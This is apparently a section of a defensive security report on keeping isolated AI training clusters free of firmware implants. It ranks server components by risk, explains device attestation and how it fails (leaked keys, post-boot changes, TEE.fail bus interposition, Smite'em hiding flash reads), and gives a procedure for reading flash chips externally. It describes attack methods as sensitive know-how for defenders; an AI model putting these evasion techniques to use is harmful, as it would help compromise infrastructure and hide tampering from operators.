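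These chips are easy to check, unlike the other small parts. On many Linux servers, `decode-dimms` prints their contents. Modules with the same part number should show the same size and timings, and the size should match the label. A memory test that writes a different value to every address and then reads them all back exposes false capacity, because the later writes overwrite the earlier ones. The operator should run the test from trusted removable media and cover all the reported memory.

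## Deciding which components matter most once the cluster is isolated

An operator with hundreds of servers can't check every firmware store equally well, so it has to prioritize components. Isolation affects the priorities because it hinders implants that steal data much more than implants that sabotage training.

### What isolation stops

In 2021 ESET, which found LoJax, reviewed malware built to attack air-gapped systems, meaning those isolated from outside networks. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) defines this malware by its hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that ESET found 17 examples over 15 years, four of which emerged in 2020. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows.

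WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's research blog, links all the known examples to advanced persistent threats, well-resourced groups that often work for a state. It adds that no publicly disclosed attack had used any of the many theoretical techniques for crossing air gaps. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists several such techniques, including sending data as ultrasound through a computer's speakers. Operators should therefore prioritize controlling USB drives over securing speakers.

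RAND also reports that much of the malware ran for years undetected. Almost half started automatically, through a software flaw, when someone plugged in the drive. Almost half could carry commands in as well as data out, so an implant in a sealed cluster might still receive commands.

ESET (2024) described GoldenJackal, a group with tools for stealing data from isolated systems in Europe. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group used USB drives and self-spreading malware. ESET says that breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one, and that the purpose is always espionage. The claim about espionage doesn't fit Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

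These cases are good evidence that attackers cross air gaps, but weak evidence about firmware implants, because the malware targeted ordinary Windows computers. ESET also warns that isolation does not protect outdated systems or make up for poor employee habits.

Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks, many of which run automated tests for leaks, had about 300 unintended communications a year. The operator of an isolated cluster should run similar tests after every network change.

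### How an implant could get in

#### Before the cluster is sealed

The manufacturer itself may work for an attacker. RAND's example is Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read other countries' classified messages for decades.

An attacker can also intercept a genuine server in transit, which the NSA's catalogue lists as one way to install its hard-drive implant. RAND cites a 2013 Washington Post report, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. The total includes ordinary malware, so it does not show how many shipments the agencies intercepted.

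More people have handled second-hand and repaired parts, including earlier users and repair shops. The American security standard NIST SP 800-53 lists changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller as reasons to inspect a part for tampering. A repaired GPU module could show several of these changes without having been tampered with, so the operator needs its repair record as well as an inspection.

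#### After the cluster is sealed

Update media are the most regular route in, because every firmware package has to arrive on them. The drive may carry malware, or the package may be compromised. RAND describes malware signed with keys stolen from Microsoft, and the SolarWinds attack, in which a supplier's compromised software reached the Pentagon. Checking a package's hash on a separate machine catches changes made after the manufacturer published it, but not changes made before.

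Maintenance equipment is harder to control because people tend to connect it during emergencies. RAND relays a Yahoo News report that the Stuxnet operation set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Iranian site. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or an engineer's computer. RAND also warns that an attacker could deliberately break an important service so that staff connect a debugging device to a network that should stay isolated. A USB cable with a hidden chip that lets someone control a computer remotely costs about $180.

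A spare part installed after sealing bypasses the original inspection, so the operator has to check it before it enters the cluster.

### Scoring the components

The ranking uses five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. A higher score means a greater concern for the defender.

- **Survival.** 3: an implant can outlast reimaging and the component's own cleaning procedure. 2: it outlasts reimaging, but a complete rewrite of the component should remove it. 1: it lasts only if the attacker also defeats a signature check. 0: reimaging removes it.
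- **Reach.** 3: host memory, model weights or training traffic. 2: only the data or devices that the component handles. 1: mainly power, settings or another component. 0: none.
- **Ease of installation.** 3: administrator rights on the host are often enough. 2: the attacker also needs a known flaw or a lot of work on the exact model. 1: only a partial or physical route is known or likely. 0: no route is public.
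- **Difficulty of detection.** 3: almost all the evidence comes from the component itself. 2: another chip or an external reader can check it. 1: the operator can log in and examine its files. 0: routine checks would expose it.
- **Use in isolation.** 3: an implant could manipulate training, spread to other servers or move data without a network connection. 2: it could alter or collect data but has little room to store or interpret it. 1: it could mostly interrupt work or help another implant. 0: it would be useless.

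The word after each score shows the strongest type of evidence for it. "Use" means investigators' findings from a real attack, "lab" means a demonstration by researchers, and "advisory" means an inference from a manufacturer's advisory or manual. "None" means there is no public evidence and the score is a judgement based on the component's design.

| Component | Survival | Reach | Ease of installation | Difficulty of detection | Use in isolation | Total |
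|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | 3, use | 3, lab | 3, lab | 2, use | 3, lab | **14** |
| Host boot firmware | 2, use | 3, use | 2, use | 2, use | 3, none | **12** |
| DPU | 2, advisory | 3, lab | 3, advisory | 1, advisory | 3, none | **12** |
| Drives | 3, use | 2, lab | 1, lab | 3, use | 3, lab | **12** |
| NIC | 1, advisory | 3, lab | 1, advisory | 3, lab | 2, none | **10** |
| GPU | 1, advisory | 3, none | 0, none | 3, lab | 3, none | **10** |
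| GPU baseboard controller (HMC) | 2, none | 2, advisory | 2, advisory | 2, none | 1, none | **9** |
| PCIe switches and retimers | 2, none | 2, none | 0, none | 3, none | 1, none | **8** |
| Programmable logic | 2, none | 1, none | 1, none | 3, none | 1, none | **8** |
| Power supplies | 2, none | 1, lab | 1, none | 3, none | 1, none | **8** |

Some of this evidence comes from older hardware. The BMC's survival score rests on iLOBleed, the drives' survival score on hard drives from before 2014, and the NIC's reach score on a simulated card. Drives score 3 for use in isolation because the laboratory backdoor leaked data through a web forum. A drive with hidden storage could also carry data out of the building when someone returns it for repair.

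#### Changing the weights

Each column of the next table counts one criterion twice:

| Component | Equal weights | Survival | Reach | Ease | Detection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | 14 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Host boot firmware | 12 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| DPU | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Drives | 12 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| NIC | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
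| GPU | 10 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| HMC | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| PCIe switches and retimers | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Programmable logic | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Power supplies | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

The BMC ranks first under every weighting. Drives are alone in second place when survival or detection counts double. When ease of installation counts double, the DPU is alone in second place and the HMC moves above the GPU. That last column suits a used server, because its previous user probably had administrator rights.

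For a new server that someone may have intercepted, the operator can leave out ease of remote installation, which matters little if the attacker had physical access to the machine. Without that criterion, drives tie with the BMC at 11, the GPU ties with the host's boot firmware at 10, and the DPU falls to 9.

Counting only the scores with "use" or "lab" evidence, the BMC gets 14, drives 12, boot firmware 9, the NIC 6, and the DPU and GPU 3 each. This count favours components that researchers have already studied. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew of never became public, so a lack of known cases is a poor reason to skip a component.

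#### Where to spend the time

A component with a high total score does not always need a long inspection. Replacing the drives and reinstalling the DPU takes less work than examining them, and the operator can clean the HMC in the same session as the BMC. The operator should do slow work, such as reading flash chips with external equipment, on the BMC and the host's boot firmware first. For the NICs and GPUs, the operator can do little beyond updating them and collecting signed measurements, so spending more hours on them would achieve less than their scores suggest.

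### Cheaper ways to attack

A sceptic would say that an attacker who can bribe an employee or steal a password has no need for a firmware implant. RAND's estimates, based on interviews with security experts, partly support this view. They rate how likely one operation is to succeed with each method, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). RAND gives these scores for the three strongest of its five classes of attacker:

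| Method | Crime groups and insiders | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws that already have a patch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the target uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to an isolated network | 2 | 2 | 4 |
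| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A standard state operation has roughly 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. A top-priority one has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

Supplied equipment scores as high as stolen credentials, but this is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it seems. The category includes office software, printers and heating systems, and putting an implant in an AI server's firmware is a much narrower task. The scores also measure the chance of success rather than the cost, and most of them assume an average technology company with basic security.

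*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats hardware backdoors as a minor concern in most security situations but a relevant one against the most capable states. It adds that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI hardware itself is insecure.

There are three reasons not to dismiss implants altogether. A state that has already built one can reuse it at little cost, as RAND notes of such attackers' tools in general. Isolation also makes some cheap methods less useful, since an attacker can't use a stolen password without a way to reach the login page. Finally, RAND's estimates cover only the theft of model weights, and an implant in a sealed cluster may be better suited to sabotage.

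Bribery still works when a cluster is isolated, and a bribed technician could also install an implant. Controls on staff access, USB drives and maintenance visits therefore protect against both bribery and implants, and most operators should put them in place before opening any servers. Basic checks of the BMC and boot firmware are still worth doing because they also close flaws that ordinary criminals can use. Detailed work on the other components makes sense for an operator who expects a determined state to target the cluster.

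### What the security-level proposals ask of hardware

RAND's report defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs (level 1) to protection against most top-priority operations by the most capable states (level 5). Its requirements for hardware become much stricter at the top:

| Level | Hardware and firmware measures |
|---|---|
| 3 | Security-minded hardware sourcing; frequent comparison of systems with a trusted baseline |
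| 4 | Source-code audits and validation for all hardware used on devices; ongoing checks for compromise on every device with access |
| 5 | Hardware built in-house or by an extremely reliable source; routine, rigorous device inspections; formal verification of key components |

Few operators could meet the level 4 requirement for a commercial AI server, because manufacturers rarely let customers audit the source code of NICs, GPUs or power supplies. RAND says level 5 was not achievable in 2024. Under level 5, staff may not connect outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem.

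Later proposals still include hardware but differ in how much they stress it. IFP, an American think tank, published a plan for a national effort to reach level 5. The plan lists hardware security first among the effort's needs and covers sabotage as well as theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting research ideas rather than weights, adds supply-chain checks at the third of its five levels and considers separate, compartmentalised supply chains for the top two.

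Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank areas for work. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Inspecting hardware or firmware before use is not in the top ten. The closest area, ranked seventh, is finding ways to audit the security of AI companies and systems.

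Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, give the most detailed requirements. Their preliminary draft, published in March 2026, would put the whole system on an isolated network. AI accelerators, the category that includes GPUs, would have to:

- accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host;
- prove their identity and firmware to another machine through attestation;
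- block the host from reading protected memory.

Before accepting a delivery, the operator would test a sample of accelerators to confirm that these features work. Sampling could reveal a design fault that affects the whole batch, but it could easily miss a single intercepted server. The draft therefore also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware in general, before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

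Today's products don't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends partly on a protected area of the host's processor. They also propose a physical limit on how much data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. This would slow theft by any implant, including one that every inspection missed, but it would not stop sabotage.

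The draft does not mention BMCs, NICs or DPUs. It leaves start-up checks for everything except accelerators to an organisation's own policies and to existing frameworks. One such framework is CNSSI 1253, an American standard for national security systems, which requires start-up checks on components that support them. An operator who adopts the draft therefore still needs separate firmware rules for the BMC, the host's boot firmware, the DPU and the drives, which have the four highest totals in the ranking.

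## Verifying devices with hardware roots of trust

A signed measurement is usually the best evidence an operator can get about a device's firmware without opening the server. Its reliability depends on the root of trust that computes the hashes and protects the signing key.

### How a device proves what it is running

Many devices follow a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on repairing compromised small devices, describes how it works:

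1. After every reset, the device runs code that its owner cannot change, usually from read-only memory.
2. This code reads a secret that is unique to the device.
3. It hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware. A one-way function, which nobody can run backwards, combines the hash with the secret to produce a new key.
4. It locks the secret until the next reset, then gives the new key to the firmware and starts it.

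Later stages can repeat the process, each using its own key in place of the secret. With F as the one-way function:

- key 1 = F(device secret, hash of firmware 1)
- key 2 = F(key 1, hash of firmware 2)

Changing one byte of firmware 1 changes key 1 and every key after it. The altered firmware cannot compute the genuine keys because the device locks the secret before that firmware starts.

The manufacturer links these keys to itself through a chain of certificates, in which each certificate's key signs the next certificate. In NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the first three certificates come with the firmware image, and NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory at the factory. The card generates the rest each time it starts, and signs its reports with the private key that matches the last certificate.

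Another machine, the requester, asks the device for the report over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard set of messages. The two first agree on a version and algorithms. The requester then reads the device's certificates and sends a random number (a nonce) as a challenge. The device signs the nonce with its private key, which shows that it holds the key and is not replaying an old answer. Finally, the requester asks for the measurements.

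Reading a device's certificates alone proves little, because they are public and a counterfeit device can copy them. NVIDIA's release notes for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.33.4030 describe cards that supplied certificates but could not yet answer a challenge or return measurements. SPDM also lets some devices return measurements without authenticating first. According to *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026), the specification discourages this.

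Speed is not a serious obstacle to verifying devices. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) found that the protocol's opening exchange took tens of milliseconds on a simulated device.

The program that checks the report is called the verifier, and the manufacturer's published hashes are its reference values. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company both vouches for its network products and supplies their reference values. The operator can write the verifier, but NVIDIA still decides which hashes count as correct.

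### Protect, detect and recover

Attestation is only one part of a sound firmware design. NIST sets out the rest in SP 800-193, written by Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*. It asks manufacturers to build three abilities into a platform:

- Protect: block unauthorised changes, for example by checking the signature on every update.
- Detect: notice a change that got through, by checking the firmware and important settings.
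- Recover: restore a good copy quickly and securely.

SP 800-193 covers protection, detection and recovery, and a product can do one well and another badly. A device may check every update but fail to detect a direct change to its flash chip, or it may detect the change and then restore a backup copy that has also been altered. Buyers should therefore ask about each ability separately for each device, since "supports SP 800-193" on a data sheet may cover the BMC but not the network cards.

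### One GPU, from challenge to verdict

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also traced how an H100 attests. With the nonce exchange added from NVIDIA's other documentation, a full run goes like this:

1. The verifier generates a random 32-byte nonce.
2. It collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU, one for its permanent identity and one for the key that signs reports. The other three, including NVIDIA's root certificate, come from the host's driver.
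3. It discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own. Otherwise a compromised driver could supply a false root and a false chain to match.
4. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It requests the report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies its driver and VBIOS versions, all signed together with the nonce.
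6. It checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
7. It downloads NVIDIA's reference files for that driver version and that VBIOS version, and checks the signatures on those too.
8. It compares the measurements with the values in the files. Any mismatch is a failure.

The GPU derives the key in step 5 from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. According to NVIDIA, the records cover firmware files as well as the hardware configuration, the chip's state after start-up, some settings that change while the GPU runs, and the driver's microcode.

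Passing NVIDIA's attestation check proves that a chip with an NVIDIA-certified key has just reported firmware and settings that match NVIDIA's published values. That chip may not be in the server being checked, because the host could forward the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere. To rule this out, the operator can compare the identity in the certificate with the one recorded for that slot and run the check on a network where no other GPU is reachable.

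Passing attestation also doesn't show that a device's manufacturer is honest, which attestation research commonly assumes. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network card with its own root of trust and assumes that the card's maker and supply chain are trustworthy.

The verifier has to run on a machine the operator already trusts, because a compromised host can print "pass" without checking anything. The researchers describe attestation in confidential computing mode, so an operator who trains in ordinary mode should confirm with NVIDIA that the GPU will attest in that mode.

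### Who supplies the roots of trust

#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA builds roots of trust into its GPUs and network cards, and also uses external roots of trust (ERoTs). According to its March 2026 description of a GB200 switch tray, each component with an ERoT has two flash stores for its image, and the ERoT measures both. An operator can therefore check the second copy, which an ordinary update may leave unchanged.

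The BMC collects these reports, and one of NVIDIA's interfaces makes the nonce optional. If the operator leaves it out, the BMC generates one. A compromised BMC could then reuse an earlier nonce and return a report from when the component was clean. The operator should always supply a new nonce from the verifier.

NVIDIA also runs a remote service that checks GPU reports, and offers tools for checking them locally. Other companies' verifiers may depend on the service. For example, Intel's attestation service passes GPU evidence to NVIDIA's and copies the result into its own report.

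#### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into their own processors, GPUs and drives. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, and its test results are public.

Caliptra 2.1 came out in October 2025. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post, describes three relevant additions: a way for the device's owner to endorse the code it runs, recovery by sending fresh firmware to a chip as it starts, and algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Microsoft, Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm also developed a key-management system for Caliptra called L.O.C.K., which lets a drive produce signed proof of a secure erase. If drives adopt it, operators would no longer have to trust the controller's own report that an erase succeeded.

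CHIPS Alliance (2026), which hosts the project, previewed version 2.2 that August and listed speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A company's involvement doesn't mean that its current products contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no chip that has shipped with it. The releases are designs, and chips based on them take time to reach servers, so the operator should ask which parts of the exact model contain Caliptra, and which version.

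#### The cloud companies' own chips

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each developed server security hardware for their own data centres, where most buyers of AI servers will never handle it.

Google's Titan chip checks the firmware of Google's servers as they start. A related open-source design, OpenTitan, began in 2019. Machine Herald (2026) reported in March that two Dell Chromebooks containing OpenTitan had gone on sale. It also cited TechRadar for Google's plan to use OpenTitan in data centres later in the year, but this is weak evidence for the plan because the report is secondhand and Machine Herald publishes machine-written news.

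Microsoft's Cerberus is a separate chip that sits between a processor and its flash memory, checks the firmware and blocks unauthorised writes. Microsoft offered the design to other companies through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group that shares data-centre designs. Microsoft's newer work may be moving to Caliptra, but its 2025 post on Caliptra doesn't mention Cerberus, so it doesn't show whether Caliptra replaces the older chip.

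Amazon's Nitro system moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards and uses a security chip to control changes to the server's firmware. Customers can use it only by renting from Amazon. TNIC's 2025 survey of cloud protections includes Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines that can attest to the software inside them. The attestation doesn't give the customer hashes of the server's BMC or network card firmware.

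#### Independent reviews

Under OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, approved outside firms review a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short report that identifies the version they examined. The programme is not a root of trust, but an operator could compare a device's measurement with the report to check whether an outside firm had reviewed the same code.

The S.A.F.E. programme was active in both years. Bryankel lists its reviewers among those who examine Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance's 2026 schedule includes a proposal by speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense to extend S.A.F.E. reports to individual software packages inside BMC firmware. A BMC usually carries one signature for its whole image, so measuring each package would help an operator find which part had changed. A review can still miss a flaw, and it applies only to the version reviewed.

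### Which parts of a server can attest

The table describes a current NVIDIA-based server. Some entries are based on NVIDIA's documents for rack-scale systems, so the operator should confirm them for an eight-GPU model.

| Component | Can it attest? | What the report covers | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Yes, with an ERoT | Both copies of the program | Saved settings |
| Host boot firmware | Yes, with an ERoT | Both copies of the program | Most settings |
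| Host boot loaders | Yes, through the TPM | The boot loaders and part of the UEFI configuration | Programs that start later |
| Host processor's security firmware and microcode | In confidential computing mode | Security version numbers on AMD; similar data on Intel | Hashes of the AMD code itself |
| GPU | Yes, from the H100 on | VBIOS, driver microcode, configuration and some running state | Programs loaded into GPU memory |
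| NVLink switches | Yes | Firmware image | Not documented in detail |
| FPGA, HMC and PCIe switch on the GPU baseboard | FPGA yes; the others probably | Firmware or circuit configuration | Settings |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 | Yes, with recent firmware | Firmware and configuration | Code injected while the card runs |
| BlueField-3 | Yes | Start-up and network firmware | Probably most files on its Linux disk |
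| BlueField-3's own BMC | Unclear | | |
| Drives | Some models | Controller firmware | Stored data |
| Motherboard PCIe switches, retimers and CPLDs | No public sign that they can | | |
| Power supplies | No public sign that they can | | |
| Memory-module data chips | No | | |

A device that can attest may return some measurements that nobody can check. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows which ConnectX-9 measurements the reference file includes. For the rest, the operator can compare values across identical cards and save them for later comparison, but a match shows only that the values are the same.

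### Where attestation fails

#### Genuine firmware with a known flaw

In the GPU example, the verifier picks its reference files by the versions the GPU reports. An old VBIOS with a known vulnerability can therefore match the reference file for its version and pass.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that a revoked driver or VBIOS is no longer usable, and that the user must switch to a version NVIDIA has not revoked. Revocation works only after NVIDIA has revoked the version, so the operator should also set a minimum version for each component and fail anything older.

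Rollback protection goes further by stopping an attacker from reinstalling old firmware, or from making old firmware look new. AMD's server processors do the second with a chain of hashes. The chip starts from a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. For the first replaceable layer:

seed for version v = the root seed hashed (255 − v) times

Firmware version 10 receives the root seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Version 11 can hash its value once more to get version 10's, but version 10 can't reverse the hash to get version 11's. An attacker who takes over version 10 therefore can't sign a report as version 11.

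The scheme fails if the root seed leaks. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract it from EPYC Milan, the first generation with this design. They first ran their own code on the processor's security controller by exploiting a firmware-decryption flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They could then recover the seed because the chip blocked unauthorised reads of its security fuses but not unauthorised writes. With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

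The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its boot flash, and a previous user of a bare-metal server might have had both. The attack code is public, and updating the firmware now would not undo an earlier theft, so the processor's own report is weak evidence on a used Milan server. The result doesn't necessarily apply to newer EPYC generations or to the keys in NVIDIA's devices.

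#### Changes after start-up

A nonce proves that the device signed the report recently, but the firmware measurements in the report may be older. Many devices hash their firmware once, at startup, and report the same hashes until the next reset.

*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) demonstrates an attack that exploits this gap. In a "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) attack, the attacker changes something after it is checked and before the device uses it. An attacker could presumably use the July 2026 ConnectX flaws in the same way.

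A cold power cycle right before attestation removes code that exists only in memory. Attestation could still miss malicious settings, such as those in the BMC settings-file flaw, because NVIDIA can't publish a reference value for settings that differ between servers.

#### Leaked and shared keys

The damage from a stolen key depends on its purpose.

| Key | What a thief could do | What limits the damage |
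|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Sign altered firmware that devices accept | Its hash won't match the reference values |
| Manufacturer's key for reference values | Add the altered firmware's hash to the accepted list | An older copy of the list, or one from a second source |
| Manufacturer's certificate key | Make counterfeit devices that look genuine | Revocation; a list of the devices the operator bought |
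| One device's attestation key | Forge that device's reports | Revoking or replacing the device |

Attestation is therefore a good defence against the first kind of theft, which defeats secure boot completely. The leaked AMI platform key shows how far one key can spread. Revocation can't begin until someone notices the theft, so it is little help against a thief who uses the key once on a chosen target.

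#### Physical theft of a key

Confidential computing on the host's processor relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the host's administrators can't read. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated this protection in *TEE.fail* on servers with DDR5 memory, the type in current AI servers. They spent less than $1,000 to build a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

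Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. Researchers recovered an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine by matching repeated patterns while the processor signed a report. With that key, they could sign false reports for computers with no protection.

The attack broke GPU attestation in practice without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, because the user's trust in the GPU depends on the processor's TEE. The team passed the check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected.

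AMD and Intel both consider such attacks out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption with a microcode update.

Someone at a courier or repair shop has the physical access the attack needs. They could extract the key, remove their equipment and send the server on, leaving nothing for an inspection to find. The published attack affects reports from the processor's TEE, but it gives no reason to distrust the ERoTs' reports on the BMC or boot firmware, which use keys stored in other chips.

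### Keys that the owner controls

Operators can defend against stolen or borrowed identities by issuing each device a second identity. ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards keep NVIDIA's certificates in one slot and have more slots for the customer's. The operator checks each card before issuing its certificate, and the cluster then accepts only cards that have one. It would reject a genuine card from another source even though the card passes NVIDIA's check.

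Installing such certificates has required a different method for each manufacturer. An OCP specification, which speakers from Google and AMD were due to present in October 2026, would standardise the process. The device generates a new key and signs a request that ties the key to the device's factory identity and current measurements. The operator can check those measurements before issuing the certificate. CHIPS Alliance expects SPDM 1.5 to include the method and Caliptra to adopt it.

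*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation similarly endorse processors' TEEs, specifically to protect against physical attacks. A simpler version needs no new technology. Chuang and colleagues suggest an allow-list of processors known to be in secure places, and Intel notes that owners can identify their machines by the platform certificates they hold.

The operator has to check devices before enrolling them, because a certificate makes a compromised device look more trustworthy. Owner-issued certificates also don't repair vulnerable firmware, and they don't help if an attacker has already copied the key they certify.

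### Verifying without an outside connection

NVIDIA's standard GPU check requires an internet connection. The method in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares the measurements on the customer's own machine but still relies on the company's online services for reference values and revocation status. In an isolated cluster, the revocation request times out and the check fails. An operator who turns that request off loses the protection against revoked firmware and devices.

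The online route also reveals information to NVIDIA, whose privacy notice for the reference service states that the company collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes the company's Trust Outpost product as an on-premises system that stores the reference and revocation data locally for isolated sites. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

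An operator can also assemble much of this by hand:

1. List the exact driver, VBIOS and network card versions that the cluster will run.
2. On a connected machine outside, download the reference files for those versions. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the commands for GPUs. The files for ConnectX cards also come with NVIDIA's firmware releases.
3. Download revocation lists. NVIDIA's signing certificate for ConnectX-7 reference files names one, as an IETF wiki page shows. The GPU verifier uses an online query instead, so ask NVIDIA for an offline equivalent.
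4. Carry the files in on inspected media and check their signatures again inside. The list of configuration options in NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* includes a store for reference files on a local disk.
5. Run the verifier on its own machine, with an NVIDIA root certificate that the operator obtained separately. Restrict access to it, since whoever controls it can approve any device.
6. Test the whole process with no outside connection before sealing the cluster. Include a device with old firmware, to confirm that the verifier rejects it.
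7. Set a maximum age for the revocation data, such as 30 days, and schedule deliveries to match.

With a shorter interval, the operator catches revoked devices sooner but brings media into the cluster more often. The operator could instead carry the GPUs' signed reports out to a connected verifier, but then a drive has to leave the cluster every time.

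## Reading firmware out of flash with external equipment

Attestation relies on keys and hashing code inside the server. An engineer can avoid both by connecting a separate reader to an SPI flash chip and copying its contents while the device that uses the chip is off. A trusted machine then compares the copy with a reference image. The process is slow and doesn't reach every place firmware is stored, but the suspect firmware never has to run.

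### Why software on the server isn't enough

iLOBleed reported firmware updates that it had blocked. Altered boot firmware can similarly deceive a program that reads the flash chip from the host. Kovah, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), of the American research organisation MITRE, demonstrated this in *Copernicus 2*. Their earlier tool, Copernicus, copied the boot flash from within the operating system, and they wrote an attack called Smite'em to defeat it:

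1. The reading program asks the chipset for up to 64 bytes of flash.
2. When the data arrives, the chipset interrupts the processor. The processor enters system management mode, which suspends the operating system and runs code that the boot firmware installed.
3. Smite'em checks whether the bytes come from an area it wants to hide. If so, it replaces them with the original ones.
4. The reading program resumes and saves the clean bytes.

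The slides list flashrom and CHIPSEC, two widely used tools, among those the attack can mislead. Turning off the interrupt isn't a reliable fix, because a helper program or a device with DMA could watch for reads and trigger the interrupt itself.

Copernicus 2 used an Intel processor feature called TXT to read the flash while system management mode was frozen, and the TPM then signed the result. This method still depends on a start-up module signed by Intel. Other researchers had found an exploitable bug in that module, which Intel later patched. An external reader can read the flash without using the host's processor.

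Reading firmware from the host is still useful as a first pass, since an operator can do it on hundreds of servers without opening them. The host's copy can also be compared with the external copy. If the external copy contains code that the host's copy lacks, and both readings are repeatable, something on the server is probably hiding that code.

### The procedure

An operator who suspects an intruder should read the flash before cleaning anything, because a forced update destroys the old contents.

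1. Save what the server reports about itself, including firmware versions, signed measurements and a copy of the boot flash made from the host.
2. Remove mains power, as for a cold power cycle, and take out the small battery on the motherboard.
3. Find the flash chips. Ask the manufacturer for a map of the board, or photograph it and look up the markings on the small chips near each controller. The data sheet gives the chip's capacity and voltage. A 3.3-volt reader can destroy a 1.8-volt chip.
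4. Attach the reader and let its software identify the chip. The result should match the marking.
5. Copy the whole chip at least three times, detaching and reattaching the clip before the last copy. Compute a SHA-256 hash of each copy, and continue until the hashes agree.
6. Move the copies to an isolated analysis machine, since a hostile image could attack the software that unpacks it. Split the image into its regions.
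7. Set aside the regions that normally differ between servers, and examine them separately.
8. Compare everything else with the reference image, including areas that should be empty.
9. Store the original copies, their hashes and a record of how they were made.

The record should identify the server, the chip's position, the reader, the clip, the power source, the software version and the person who did the work. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) describes a similar routine, in which researchers read each chip several times, hashed every image, and noted the clip position and power stability so they could explain any differences.

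The copies need protection too, because anyone with a copy of a BMC's flash may be able to extract its passwords.

#### Splitting the image

One older BMC divides its flash as follows:

| Region | Size | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 1 MB | Should match the reference exactly |
| Saved settings | 3 MB | Varies; list every file and account for it |
| Main file system | 16 MB | Should match the reference exactly |
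| Kernel | 3 MB | Should match the reference exactly |
| Web pages | 8.25 MB | Should match the reference exactly |
| Boot loader settings | 64 KB | Varies; read each setting |

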